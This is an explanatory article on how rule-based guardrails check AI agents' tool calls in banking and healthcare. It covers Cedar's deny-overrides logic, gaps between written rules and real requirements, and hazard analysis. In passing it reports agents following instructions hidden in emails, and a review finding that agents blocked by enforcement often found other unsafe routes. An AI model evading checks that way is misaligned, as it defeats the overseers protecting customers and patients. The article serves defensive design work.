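# Stale and Incomplete Rules in Guardrails for Financial and Medical AI Agents

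## What a rule-based guardrail guarantees, and what it leaves out

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. For example, an agent can issue a customer's refund itself if it has access to the shop's refund system. A guardrail is software that sits between the agent and its tools and checks each action before it runs, then allows it, refuses it or escalates it to a person. A rule-based guardrail uses explicit rules to make that decision, so the same request with the same facts always gets the same answer.

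Such guardrails are already on sale. Amazon Web Services announced one in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). It runs outside the agent's code and checks every call the agent makes to a tool behind its gateway. Staff can write the rules in plain English, and the service converts them into Cedar, an open policy language of permit and forbid rules.

A model can misread an instruction, or follow a malicious one hidden in an email, but a guardrail that caps refunds at $500 will still block a larger refund. However, the guardrail enforces its rules exactly as written, even if they omit a case or if the law or the business has changed since someone wrote them.

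### How a guardrail decides a tool call

AWS's *Policy Overview* gives the example of a $450 refund on order 12345. The model outputs a tool call, which is structured data containing the refund tool's name, the order number and the amount. A gateway intercepts the call before it reaches the refund system. It takes the user's identity and role from their login token, and the operation and its arguments from the call. The gateway combines these into one authorization request, which also identifies the resource involved.

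The guardrail then matches those facts against its rules, each of which is a condition that is either true or false. The single rule in the example permits a refund if the username is "refund-agent" and the amount is below $500. Both conditions are met, so the refund goes through.

With many rules, two of them can match the same request and point in opposite directions. Cedar resolves every such conflict the same way: a forbid beats a permit. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe forbids as guardrails in their own right, since no permit that anyone adds later can override them. The whole procedure fits on one line:

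> allow the call ⇔ at least one permit matches it, and no forbid matches it

The engine refuses everything else, including any request that matches no rule. The decision for an unmatched request is the default, and in Cedar it is always a refusal.

This way of resolving conflicts is generally called deny-overrides. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to the access-control standard XACML, also defines permit-overrides and first-applicable. Under first-applicable, the first matching rule in the list decides the outcome, so if a bank lists "customers may transfer money" above "nobody may transfer from a frozen account", customers can still transfer money from frozen accounts. Under deny-overrides, someone can add a prohibition without first reading every permit. Deny-overrides also allows a quick emergency stop. AWS's *Common policy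 patterns* includes a forbid rule with no conditions, which blocks every tool behind the gateway at once.

The ACAL draft allows four results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable for a request outside the policy's reach, and Indeterminate for an evaluation that could not reach an answer. Cedar returns only Permit or Deny, even in the last two cases, which can be risky when evaluation fails. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the engine ignores a rule that fails with an error. If that rule was a forbid and some permit also matches, the call goes through. A separate tool, the validator, catches such errors beforehand, provided that the requests conform to the declared data format.

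The guarantee also depends on which facts the rules can use. According to the product's current AWS documentation, a rule can use only the tool's input and the caller's attributes. The agent fills in the tool's input, so a rule that reads an argument called "payee verified" would rely on the agent's own claim. For this reason, *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) takes such facts from a snapshot of the company's own database instead.

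The main alternative to rules is a second language model that acts as judge, reading each proposed call and scoring how likely it is to be a violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) compares the two using an assistant that sends email and money. A rule can enforce a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient without error, because the check is only arithmetic. Enforcing "Never email personal data to a recipient off the approved list" requires recognising personal data, and a judge will raise some false alarms and miss some violations. Moving the judge's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and Ray shows that no method using the same information can improve on a fixed best trade-off between them. A rule makes neither kind of error about the condition it tests, but a judge can object to cases for which nobody wrote a rule. When Sankar and colleagues had a model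 judge sessions that their rules had already passed, some of its objections identified genuine requirements missing from the rules, and others were plain misreadings of the evidence.

### A payments agent and a records agent

Two small rule sets show most of what can go wrong. The first is for an agent that transfers money for a bank's customers, and the second is for an agent that reads and updates patients' records.

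| Rule | Content | Facts the guardrail needs |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | A transfer over $10,000 needs human approval | Amount; any approval on file |
| T2 | The bank must have verified the payee | Payee's verification status |
| T3 | The account must belong to the authenticated customer | Account owner; identity of the logged-in customer |
| R1 | Only the treating team may read the record | Members of the patient's team; identity of the reader |
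| R2 | A change needs a clinician's sign-off | A sign-off for this particular change |
| R3 | No order may exceed the drug's maximum single dose | Drug; dose; a table of maximum doses |

In Cedar, a permit policy would allow ordinary transfers and record access, and each of these rules would be a forbid policy that restricts them. For example, one would forbid a transfer *unless* the bank has verified the payee. T1 calls for escalation, but Cedar can only allow or deny a request. The usual workaround is to forbid large transfers unless an approval is on file, and to have the surrounding software ask a person for one. The "unless" clause only lifts that rule's prohibition, so a $12,000 transfer with an approval still has to satisfy T2 and T3.

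A patient's cardiologist, at another clinic, has prescribed warfarin, a blood thinner. The patient sees the family doctor about a sore knee, and the practice's agent drafts an order for 400 mg of ibuprofen. The order passes all three rules because the practice belongs to the treating team (R1), the doctor signs the order (R2), and the dose is within the maximum (R3). But the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, so for the patient's safety, the order should be blocked, at least until someone has reviewed the combination. The guardrail allows it because none of the rules covers drug combinations.

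Under R2, the clinician who signs an order may notice the interaction, but only if they know about the warfarin. Medda and Gong (2026), in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care*, cite a survey by Kern and colleagues of 88 people in the United States whose outpatient care was split among several providers. A fifth said their own doctor was not consistently up to date on their specialist care, and 18% reported an adverse event that they attributed to poor coordination. The kinds of event reported included interactions between drugs from different prescribers. The sample is small and comes from one care organisation, so it can't show how common the problem is elsewhere. It does show that the problem occurs in practice, and that a human signature doesn't fix a rule set when the human lacks the same fact as the rules.

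The same problem can arise with the payments agent. Suppose a customer asks it to send $4,000 from their own account to a verified payee, but a court has frozen the account. The transfer still passes T1, T2 and T3.

### The specification gap

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, give the cleanest definition of what has gone wrong in these cases. Let *s* be the state of the world that bears on an action: the database records, the conversation so far, the system's settings. Let *a* be a concrete action, meaning a tool call with its arguments filled in. A policy is then a function that takes a pair (*s*, *a*) and returns either permit or deny. There are two such functions in play. The specified policy, Spec, is what the written documents amount to. The required policy, Req, is what the business, the regulator and the customer in fact demand, whether or not anyone wrote it down.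 The gap is the set of pairs on which they differ:

> Gap(Spec, Req) = {(*s*, *a*) : Spec(*s*, *a*) ≠ Req(*s*, *a*)}

The gap consists of pairs of a state and an action. A list of dangerous actions would not describe it, because an ibuprofen order that is dangerous for a patient on warfarin is harmless for a patient who doesn't take it.

Choi and colleagues study agents that read policy documents, so their Spec comes from prose. A guardrail instead runs an executable rule set, which is a third function, Rule. At run time, the guardrail errs where Rule differs from Req, which can happen because the prose misstates the requirement or because the rules mistranslate the prose. In an example from Choi and colleagues, an airline's manual offers $50 "if a flight is delayed and the customer requests a modification", but the airline meant to compensate anyone on a delayed flight. Even a perfect translation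 of that manual into rules would be wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains a translation error. Its sample requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but its sample rule permits only amounts below 500, so the engine refuses a refund of exactly $500. Comparing the rules with the written policy would reveal the refund error but not the airline's, because the airline's rules would match its manual.

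The gap also has two directions, and they behave so differently that a single count of "errors" hides most of what an organisation needs to find out:

> Missed cases = {(*s*, *a*) : Rule permits, Req denies}
>
> Wrongful refusals = {(*s*, *a*) : Rule denies, Req permits}

An escalation counts as a denial here because it does not let the action through by itself, though a needless escalation does less harm than a flat refusal. The ibuprofen order and the transfer from the frozen account are missed cases. The $500 refund is a wrongful refusal. So is a blocked transfer by a daughter who holds power of attorney over her father's account. T3 blocks the payment because she logs in as herself and the account is his, even though she has the legal right to make it.

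When a guardrail wrongly refuses a request, someone usually notices and can complain, for example by calling the bank. When it misses an action it should have blocked, the log shows an ordinary "allowed" entry that looks the same as the correct ones, and the mistake may come to light only through the harm it causes. An organisation that repairs its rules in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them, because most complaints are about refusals. But wrongful refusals can also be dangerous in medicine, where blocking an urgent drug can injure a patient just as allowing the wrong one can.

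Choi and colleagues use the same definition to distinguish two ways an agent can fail. In an execution failure, the agent breaks the written rules, for example by misreading the policy or skipping a required check. In an alignment failure, the agent follows the written rules faithfully, but the rules are wrong. (This is narrower than the usual sense of aligning AI with human values.) A guardrail prevents the first kind of failure. If the agent tries to pay an unverified payee, T2 stops it, however confused the model was. A guardrail can't prevent the second kind, because the agent is complying with the rules it enforces. It makes wrongful refusals worse, since a model reading the airline's manual might have guessed the intention and paid the $50, but a rule would still block the payment. Choi and colleagues observe that the enforcement systems they reviewed all assume the specification is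 complete and correct.

Whether missed cases are rare enough to tolerate depends on which requests arrive, and the guardrail affects this because an agent usually tries something else after a refusal. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes one experiment in which enforcement blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the review gives most of the field's main claims its lowest grade of certainty. The mechanism is still plausible. If a guardrail blocks the routes its rules cover, an agent that keeps trying will make a larger share of its attempts through routes they don't cover. Ray makes the mathematical point that when blocking changes later proposals, error rates from unguarded runs need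 not predict error rates with the guardrail in place.

Some parts of the gap cannot be closed by any rule that uses only the available facts. Suppose two patients have identical records at the family practice, but one of them takes warfarin from the other clinic. A rule that reads only the practice's records must decide both patients' orders the same way, while Req decides them differently, so the rule will get one of them wrong. Fixing this requires a data feed from the other clinic, and then a rule that uses it. Timing also limits what a guardrail can enforce. Ray proves that a guardrail that must decide before an irreversible action can exactly enforce a requirement only if any breach shows at a definite moment. The requirement that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment does not meet this condition. The guardrail must decide on the payment before the confirmation is due,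 so allowing the payment risks a breach, and blocking it stops a customer who was about to confirm.

### Why a proof of correct enforcement does not help

Several guardrail engines come with mathematical proofs. Disselkoen and colleagues modeled Cedar in Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. They proved that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule, that the engine refuses any request without a matching permit rule, and that the order of the rules never affects the outcome. Work on the proofs uncovered four bugs in the validator, and automated testing, much of it against the model, found 21 more across the software. A bank has good reason to prefer an engine checked this way.

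It's easy to slide from "the engine is provably correct" to "the agent provably can't do anything it shouldn't". The second claim does not follow, and the reason is short. Write *P* for the rule set:

1. Proved, for every *P*: if the guardrail allows (*s*, *a*), then *P* permits (*s*, *a*).
2. Wanted: if the guardrail allows (*s*, *a*), then Req permits (*s*, *a*).
3. The step from 1 to 2 needs a further premise, that Req permits whatever *P* permits. Line 1 is true even of a *P* that permits everything, so it cannot supply that premise.

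The missing premise is that *P* has no missed cases. Because the theorem holds for all rule sets, it can't distinguish a good one from a bad one. Sankar and colleagues, whose theorem about their own guardrail has the form of line 1, acknowledge that their proofs do not catch omissions in the rules. Ray likewise defines "certified" as relative to a given set of conditions. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, a position paper from April 2026, extends this reasoning to where rules sit in a system, counting a badly placed rule as a design failure even if it executes correctly.

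Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, put the point still more sharply for one common design, a list of prohibitions in front of a model whose other decisions pass through unchanged. Let *H* be the set of requests that match a prohibition, and let *G*(*s*, *a*) be what comes out of the guardrail:

A rule-based guardrail *G* uses a set *H* of prohibited state-action pairs. If the pair (*s*, *a*) is in *H*, then *G*(*s*, *a*) = deny. Otherwise *G*(*s*, *a*) = *a*, so the guardrail allows any unsafe action whose pair is outside *H*.

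On unsafe requests outside *H*, harmful actions get through at the same rate with the guardrail as without it. The argument already assumes that the code has no bugs, runs on every request and receives the facts undistorted, so better engineering won't stop more of these actions. Only a larger *H* will, but hand-written prohibitions often block requests that the policy allows.

Cedar is less exposed to this problem than a deny list because it refuses requests by default. It stops an unsafe request that matches no permit, even if nobody foresaw that request. How much this protects depends on how broad the permits are, and they can be very broad. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, a copy of an AWS tutorial, sets up an insurance company's agent with a baseline rule that permits every authenticated user to call every tool, then adds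 a prohibition for one tool. With that baseline, the default refusal never applies to those users, and the guardrail works as a deny list. Narrower permits let fewer unsafe requests through but don't stop them all. The transfer from the frozen account matches the permit for ordinary transfers and matches no forbid, so Cedar allows it even though it refuses by default.

Tests can miss the same hazards as the rules when both come from the same source. In Medda and Gong's dementia-care design, a language model proposes actions and a deterministic gate permits, defers or denies them. They tested it on 18 scenarios derived from documented care failures and policy obligations. The design satisfied all 18 with no call that broke policy, while two simpler designs satisfied two and one. Medda and Gong claim only that the system conforms to its design, and leave effects on patients to later trials.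 If they had overlooked a hazard, it would be missing from both the rules and the scenarios, and the design would still have scored 18 out of 18.

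## How rules are derived from written policy and hazard analysis

None of the records agent's rules would stop the ibuprofen order, and the failure could have happened at any of four points. The practice may have no document that covers drug combinations. Its protocol may contain only the instruction to "prescribe safely", which no program can test. The protocol may name warfarin and ibuprofen, but the guardrail may not receive the cardiologist's prescriptions. Or the programmer may have had everything needed but written a rule that compares brand names, so an order for Advil gets through. Depending on the cause, someone has to discover the requirement, reword it, obtain the data or correct the code.

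### Requirements nobody wrote down

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, looked for written requirements in benchmarks, the sets of scored tasks that researchers use to test whether agents behave safely. Developers tune their agents to score well, so whatever a benchmark rewards becomes a working definition of a safe agent. The team selected 80 benchmarks from 553 candidate papers and sorted them by their instructions on what the agent should do or avoid.

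| Safety requirements in the benchmark | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | The agent should refuse to help forge a passport, but has no instruction to refuse |
| A goal whose key word has no definition | 19 | "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill" |
| Checkable rules for everything the agent does | 5 | No cancellation once the customer has flown any part of the trip |
| Checkable rules for a single task | 2 | Ask permission before clicking the button that creates a group |
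| Unclear | 5 | |

Of the 80 benchmarks, 68 (85%) have no requirement against which anyone could check the agent's actions. The unwritten norms also differ between benchmarks. In one, the agent should always ask before it shares private information, while in another it should share confidential information wherever the social context makes that suitable.

Working out the rules afterwards from the scoring is hard. Hong and colleagues planned to do this for 20 benchmarks but abandoned the plan because the tasks often conflicted. In a benchmark for sales software, one task requires the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to say whether a sales lead is qualified "considering recent discussions". Another requires it to answer almost the same question, so no single rule fits both tasks. A bank that tries to infer its unwritten rules from old decisions could have the same problem.

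All five benchmarks with checkable general rules test agents that have few tools and a narrow job, such as selling airline tickets. With so few tools, someone can go through every action and work out when the agent should refuse it. But 20 of the 25 benchmarks for narrow agents have no such rules, so a narrow job doesn't guarantee that anyone has done this. These figures describe research benchmarks, and Hong and colleagues caution that such benchmarks may reflect researchers' interests more than the needs of deployed systems. Banks and hospitals do have manuals, and the 85% figure is not an estimate of how many of them lack written requirements.

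### What a program can check

Rules cannot enforce every written requirement. To find out how many they can enforce, Hong and colleagues examined three policies: one for an airline's customer-service agent (from the benchmark τ²-Bench), one for a voice assistant in a car (CAR-bench), and one for an assistant that works with medical records (MedAgentBench). MedAgentBench had no policy, so they had language models write one. They excluded sentences that only gave information, that no behaviour of the agent could satisfy, or that assumed tools the agent doesn't have. For each of the remaining 126 requirements, they assessed whether at least one of six kinds of check could enforce it.

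| Kind of check | What the software does | Example for the payments or records agent |
|---|---|---|
| API validation | Tests a tool call's arguments before the call runs | Refuse a transfer from an account the customer doesn't own |
| Schema constraint | Rejects output that lacks the required form | Reject a drug order with no dose unit |
| Temporal logic | Requires calls to come in a certain order | Block every other tool until the customer has logged in |
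| Information flow | Tracks where data came from and limits where it can go | Keep one patient's results out of another patient's letter |
| User confirmation | Asks the user directly, without relying on the model to ask | Display the exact transfer and wait for a click |
| Response template | Shows fixed text in place of the model's wording | Print a standard receipt after a transfer |

At least one check could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). Ordinary programming is enough for 88 of those, mostly API validation (as in rules T1 to T3 and R1 to R3). The other five need temporal logic or information flow, and all five come from the medical policy. That policy also had the lowest share of enforceable requirements, at 34 of 57 (60%), compared with 42 of 51 (82%) for the airline policy and 17 of 18 (94%) for the car policy. The 74% average is therefore too optimistic for medical records,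 to the extent that a policy written by language models resembles a real one.

The remaining 33 requirements mostly concern what the agent says or how it reasons. Some prescribe a manner, such as requiring a medical assistant to stay neutral and offer no medical judgement. Others forbid the agent to make up information, or set the order of a conversation, such as asking for the passenger's details before the trip's. Some look precise but depend on common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but a program can't tell whether "this delay ruined my holiday" counts as asking.

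An organisation can reword some of these requirements until a program can check them. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A program can enforce this rule, but it differs from the original requirement. A customer who writes "I'd like my money back, please" has asked explicitly, yet the tool stays blocked, so the rule introduces wrongful refusals in addition to the specification gap. The airline should decide knowingly whether that is acceptable, because anyone who later reads only the rule will not see what it replaced.

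The 74% also includes requirements that can be enforced only if someone supplies the necessary facts. Hong and colleagues coded 23 of the 34 enforceable medical requirements. One was already in the benchmark's software, and the other ten needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A pharmacist could list those units, but the requirement has no rule until someone does.

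Some checks also needed information that the tool calls didn't include. The airline's cancellation tool took only a ticket number, so the researchers added a field for the user's number, which the check compares with the ticket's owner. They had to add fields to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical tools. Since the agent fills in the new field itself, a bank should take the user's number from the login token instead.

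The third part of the work tested the coded rules on agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-5, which had the full policy in their instructions. With the guardrail on, violations of the coded rules necessarily fell to zero. Without it, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% of airline tasks, 21% of car tasks and 23% of medical tasks, rising to 62% of medical tasks when the simulated user tried to manipulate the agent. Newer models may do better. The guardrail did not make the agents less useful. GPT-5 completed 72% of car tasks with it and 59% without, and 67% of medical tasks with it and 59% without. The airline results also rose, but by amounts that chance could explain. Based on the logs, Hong and colleagues suggest that an agent whose action is blocked learns the reason and tries a permitted route. The experiment counts only violations that the coded rules detect, so it does not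 measure how many they miss.

### One medical policy, two rule sets

The medical policy that Hong and colleagues created has 88 requirements. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, gave the same policy to a pipeline that writes Cedar rules automatically. A language model reads the agent's instructions, its tool definitions and the policy, and drafts the rules. Cedar's analysis tools then reject drafts that contain syntax errors, unknown fields, contradictions or rules that can never apply. A second model checks whether the rules match the meaning of the prose, and the drafting model revises them using all the problems found.

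Mondl and colleagues report that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded ones, but they don't say how many of the policy's 88 requirements their rules cover. Their published files contain 39 forbid rules and one permit that allows everything else. According to the label on each forbid rule, 19 come from the policy's text and cover 17 of its numbered clauses. The other 20 come from the earlier team's code and were added to make the comparison fair. The claim of wider coverage may be true, but the clause count can't confirm it, because one clause can contain several requirements.

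Four of the policy's eight sections have no Cedar rules because they cover matters such as how the agent presents itself and frames clinical reasoning. Mondl and colleagues dropped ten clauses from the other sections, nearly always because a program would have to judge the meaning of text to enforce them. For example, the dropped clauses require the agent to summarise a record instead of pasting it in full, and forbid it to help anyone re-identify a patient or to claim that a task has succeeded before checking. Another, which bears directly on safety, forbids the agent to fill in details that the user left out. Cedar cannot enforce this because it has no way to determine whether the doctor specified the dose in an order for 400 mg or the model guessed it.

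Clauses that did become rules sometimes changed on the way:

- The policy tells the agent to retrieve only what it needs. The rule forbids retrieving more than 50 entries at once, and the number 50 is the translators' own choice.
- The policy requires the user to confirm an allergy review before a drug order. The rule accepts an earlier message that matches a pattern of words such as "reviewed" or "none". It never compares the drug with the patient's allergies.
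- The policy allows backdated entries when the user explicitly asks for them. One of the rules copied from the program code refuses any drug order dated more than an hour from the current time, with no exception.

The worst conflict concerns urgent orders. The policy lets the agent mark a request for a test or service as urgent ("stat") only if the user asked for urgency, and a Cedar rule enforces this. Another rule, copied from the code, blocks any such request whose priority is set to anything other than "stat". If a user orders a blood test without asking for urgency, the first rule blocks "stat" and the second blocks "routine", so the request can get through only if the agent leaves the priority blank. According to comments in the files, the copied rule matches the benchmark's data and does not follow from the policy. The copied rule fired 280 times in the test.

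That test replayed recorded sessions through the Cedar rules and counted how many the rules would have blocked. Of the sessions on the 300 ordinary tasks with the hand-coded guardrail already on, the Cedar rules would have blocked 167, including 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to write to a record. Mondl and colleagues interpret such blocks as violations that the 23 hand-coded rules missed. Some surely are, but a single rule forbidding every write would have blocked all 86 and scored better. Nobody checked how many of the blocked actions were permissible, so the test gives no rate of wrongful refusals, though the urgent-order rule shows there were probably some.

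A replayed agent also can't respond to a refusal. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the user to confirm the patient and the content before a write, and a live agent might have asked for that confirmation. By subtraction, Cedar also blocked 82 of the 214 sessions that had no write attempt, although Mondl and colleagues describe such sessions as impossible to block. They warn that rules this narrow can lead developers to switch the protection off.

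### Financial policy in Lean

Cedar can express only fairly simple conditions. Lean, the proof language Cedar's designers used to verify their engine, can express almost any mathematical condition, which makes it attractive for trading limits. *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes a guardrail that uses Lean. Compliance officers write limits in English, for example that no trade may exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, a theorem-proving model from the company Harmonic, translates the limits into Lean. When an agent proposes a trade, the software expresses the claim that the trade satisfies the limits as a mathematical statement, and the trade goes through only if Lean can verify a proof of that statement.

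Rashie did not measure how accurately Aristotle translates the limits. The paper leaves that to a first phase of deployment, in which a firm would compare Lean's verdicts with those of human reviewers while the system cannot block anything. The one performance figure, 5 microseconds per check, comes from Amazon's tests of Cedar. Rashie nevertheless claims mathematical certainty of compliance, partly because Aristotle repairs its translation whenever Lean rejects it. Lean rejects invalid proofs and code that doesn't make sense, but it cannot check whether a rule matches what the compliance officer meant. If Aristotle applies the 10% limit to the capital the firm had in the morning, and the officer meant the capital left at the time of the trade, both versions compile and every later proof is valid. Rashie identifies the translation as the system's main weakness, but mostly because an attacker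 could interfere with it.

*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (2026) describes a model that turned 87 regulatory cases into constraints for a solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once. A typical case needed 13 variables and 31 constraints. People then compared the constraints with the original case, and the model revised the faulty ones. Typical errors included leaving out affected clients, failing to set a fine to zero where none was due, and writing constraints that contradicted each other. A solver can find only the contradictions by itself. Constraints that leave out a client are still consistent with each other, so a human reader had to notice the omission.

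Other financial systems do not enforce the rules they generate. *VERAFI* (2025) generates formal rules for financial questions but places them in the agent's prompt as guidance, so the agent can ignore them. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) extracts rules from a bank's lending policies and uses them to flag exceptions and missing information in corporate loan files. Sankar and colleagues do enforce policies written in Lean, and they blocked every forbidden call in their tests. However, the tests used τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks, and their own Lean policy determined which calls counted as forbidden.

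The Cedar pipeline uses a second language model to review translations, but there is evidence against relying on one. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found that language models explain access policies fluently but cannot work out precisely which requests a policy allows, even when the model's own explanation serves as the specification. The paper's tool instead computes the set of allowed requests mathematically and uses a model only to simplify the description, discarding the simplified version if it differs too much from the computed set. With this tool, people reviewing policy changes got the hardest part of the task right 93% of the time, against 39% without it. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the finding about their limits may no longer hold. The improvement in human review depends less on the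 model, because a person who can see exactly what a rule allows can compare that with what they meant.

### How a faithful translation can still be wrong

Even a careful reader who translates one sentence at a time can produce bad rules, because policies don't work one sentence at a time. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati measured this on five public access policies, each of which comes both as prose and as formal rules. One of the authors and three Claude models read only the prose and wrote down every prohibition they found in it. A program then went through every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy, and looked for requests that a prohibition blocks although the formal rules grant them. Writing *c* for the prohibition, the test is:

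> *c* is sound ⇔ there is no request *x* such that *c* blocks *x* and the policy grants *x*

The important measurement covers sentences with an explicit restriction, marked by "only", "except" or "unless". Of the author's 23 prohibitions from such sentences, 16 were unsound (0.70). The three models' rates were 0.50, 0.58 and 0.66. The author and the models therefore made the same kind of mistake, mostly on the same sentences. For 15 of the 31 restrictions in the documents, every translation was wrong.

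Prohibitions derived from a policy can wrongly block requests because of how people write policies. An author who writes "only" is usually thinking of the current section, but permissions elsewhere in the document also apply. In one policy, Rule 7 lets only the sales department send, view and search invoices, while Rule 12 lets auditors read them. A prohibition that follows Rule 7 exactly blocks the auditors. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati traced about 137,000 wrongly blocked requests to the rules that permit them, and in 97% of cases that rule was not the one the prohibition came from. Limiting each prohibition to the company named in its section heading fixed only 11 of 79, because the restriction usually applied to a smaller subsection that the data had no field for.

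If installed unchecked, the prohibitions would have blocked between 16% and 78% of what the two affected policies grant. Random testing could easily have missed some of the errors. A prohibition that wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 requests has about an even chance of passing a test on 1,000 of those requests. Twelve of the models' 113 prohibitions had the opposite fault. They were vacuous rules, which match no request and so pass the soundness test trivially.

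Only two of the five policies contain explicit restrictions, so the rates describe two documents and are weak evidence of how common the problem is. The audit also assumes the formal rules are correct. If whoever wrote Rule 12 was wrong to admit the auditors, the prohibition from Rule 7 is right. The check shows only that two parts of a policy conflict, and a person has to decide which part prevails when the prose doesn't settle it.

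The healthcare policy in the audit has no explicit restriction, so this example uses an invented hospital policy to show the error on medical records. Rule R1 comes from a sentence in section 2, on clinics: "Only the treating team may read a patient's record." A pharmacist may read the record of any patient with an open drug order (section 5, on the pharmacy), and the emergency physician on duty may read the record of any patient in the department (section 7, on emergencies). A programmer who has read only as far as section 2 writes R1 as a Cedar forbid rule under which nobody may read a record *unless* they belong to the treating team. A patient with an open drug order arrives in the emergency department, and four people try to read the record.

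| Reader | On the treating team? | Whole policy | With R1 as a forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | Yes | Allows (section 2) | Allows |
| Pharmacist | No | Allows (section 5) | Refuses |
| Emergency physician | No | Allows (section 7) | Refuses |
| Receptionist | No | Refuses | Refuses |

R1 blocks three of these requests, two of which the policy allows. Adding permits for the pharmacist and the physician would change nothing, because a forbid overrides a permit. The programmer can either add both exceptions to the "unless" clause or replace the forbid with three permits, one per section, so that Cedar refuses the receptionist by default. The permits are easier to maintain, since a new section needs only a new permit, but they work only if no broader permit allows the receptionist's request.

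### Hazard analysis as a source of requirements

Even a perfect translation of written policy can't produce a rule about drug interactions if no document mentions them. Hazard analysis starts from the harm and works back to the requirement. One such method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation and for self-driving vehicles, looks for harm that arises from the way parts of a system interact, even when every part works as designed. This is what happened with the ibuprofen order, where the doctor, the agent and the guardrail all did their jobs.

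The analysis begins with *losses*, the outcomes that the people involved will not accept. For the records agent, one loss is that a patient is harmed by treatment. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as an active order in the record that is dangerous for this patient. The analysts then list the actions by which the agent can affect that state and ask when each would create the hazard. Those cases are the *unsafe control actions*. The method covers four kinds: acting when one shouldn't, failing to act, acting at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and continuing too long or stopping too soon. Reversing each unsafe control action gives a requirement, called a *constraint*.

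| Unsafe control action | Constraint | Can the guardrail enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders ibuprofen for a patient who takes warfarin | No order may interact dangerously with a current medicine | Yes, given a complete list of medicines and a table of interactions |
| The agent reads a critical blood result and alerts nobody | A clinician must see every critical result within an hour | No, because there is no action to refuse; this needs a separate alarm |
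| The agent places an order before the patient's list of medicines has loaded | No order before the list arrives | Yes, if the guardrail can tell whether the list has arrived |
| The agent keeps renewing a five-day course of painkillers | No renewal beyond the maximum duration without review | Only if it can see the earlier orders |

The constraint on interactions becomes a new rule for the records agent, R4. Let *d* be the drug in the order and *p* the patient:

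> R4: forbid the order if some *m* in Medicines(*p*) interacts dangerously with *d*

The next step in STPA is to identify how the unsafe action could happen despite the constraint. R4 would still allow the ibuprofen if Medicines(*p*) lacked the cardiologist's prescription, as it does here. The analysis therefore produces two requirements, the rule and a feed of prescriptions from other clinics. Someone reading the protocol might have found only the rule.

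Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt the method by first listing everyone the agent affects, including people who never use it. They ask what each person values and treat a violation of any of those values as a loss. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and an agent that manages the user's calendar moves a meeting that clashes with the appointment and emails the colleague to explain why. None of these steps is a malfunction, but an analyst can see the loss after writing down that the user values privacy and that colleagues receive the emails. From this analysis, the researchers derive the requirement that notifications contain only what the recipient needs. They then turn it into a specification that software can check, under which details of an event are private from people who aren't attending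 it and private data must not flow into an email.

Asking the same question reveals another gap in the records agent's rules. Suppose the agent moves a patient's physiotherapy appointment because of a psychiatric one, and gives the reason in a letter to the physiotherapy clinic. R1 controls who reads the record, R2 covers changes to it, and R3 and R4 apply to drug orders, but none of them covers outgoing letters. Doshi and colleagues distinguish four ways to handle a constraint: forbid certain actions, require certain actions, permit safe actions without asking, and have a person confirm doubtful ones. The practice could forbid the agent from including anything from the psychiatric record in messages to other clinics unless the patient approves an exception.

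There is little evidence so far that the method works for agents. Doshi and colleagues built a small mathematical model of the calendar agent. An automatic search over sequences of limited length found leaks without the constraints and none with them. This result supports the constraints they had already written, but it doesn't show whether another team using the method would discover hazards that it would otherwise miss.

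The number of candidate requirements is a practical problem. Hong and colleagues ran an automated version of STPA on the medical benchmark, which produced 5,138 candidates for an assistant with eight tools. They kept a random 4%, had a model merge those into 77, drew 20 at random and split these into single conditions, which left 38 after removing duplicates. Those 38 are part of the 88-requirement policy. Random selection was reasonable for an experiment that needed an unbiased sample, but a hospital would have to rank the candidates by the harm they could prevent, which takes clinicians' time. Automated STPA also still depends on clinicians' knowledge. It requires someone to ask when ordering a drug is dangerous, but the quality of the answer depends on what the person answering knows. The table above has a row for ibuprofen and warfarin because the combination is a known danger.

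### Linking each requirement to a rule, a test or a gap

When requirements come from manuals, hazard analysis and old program code, it is hard to tell which ones the rules cover. A traceability table tracks this by listing each requirement with its source and either a rule that has a test or a gap that someone has acknowledged. Here is one for the records agent, using the invented hospital policy.

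| Source | Requirement | Rule | Test | Admitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sections 2, 5 and 7 | Only people with a right to a record may read it | R1, with exceptions for pharmacists and emergency physicians | Refuse the receptionist; allow the pharmacist | None known |
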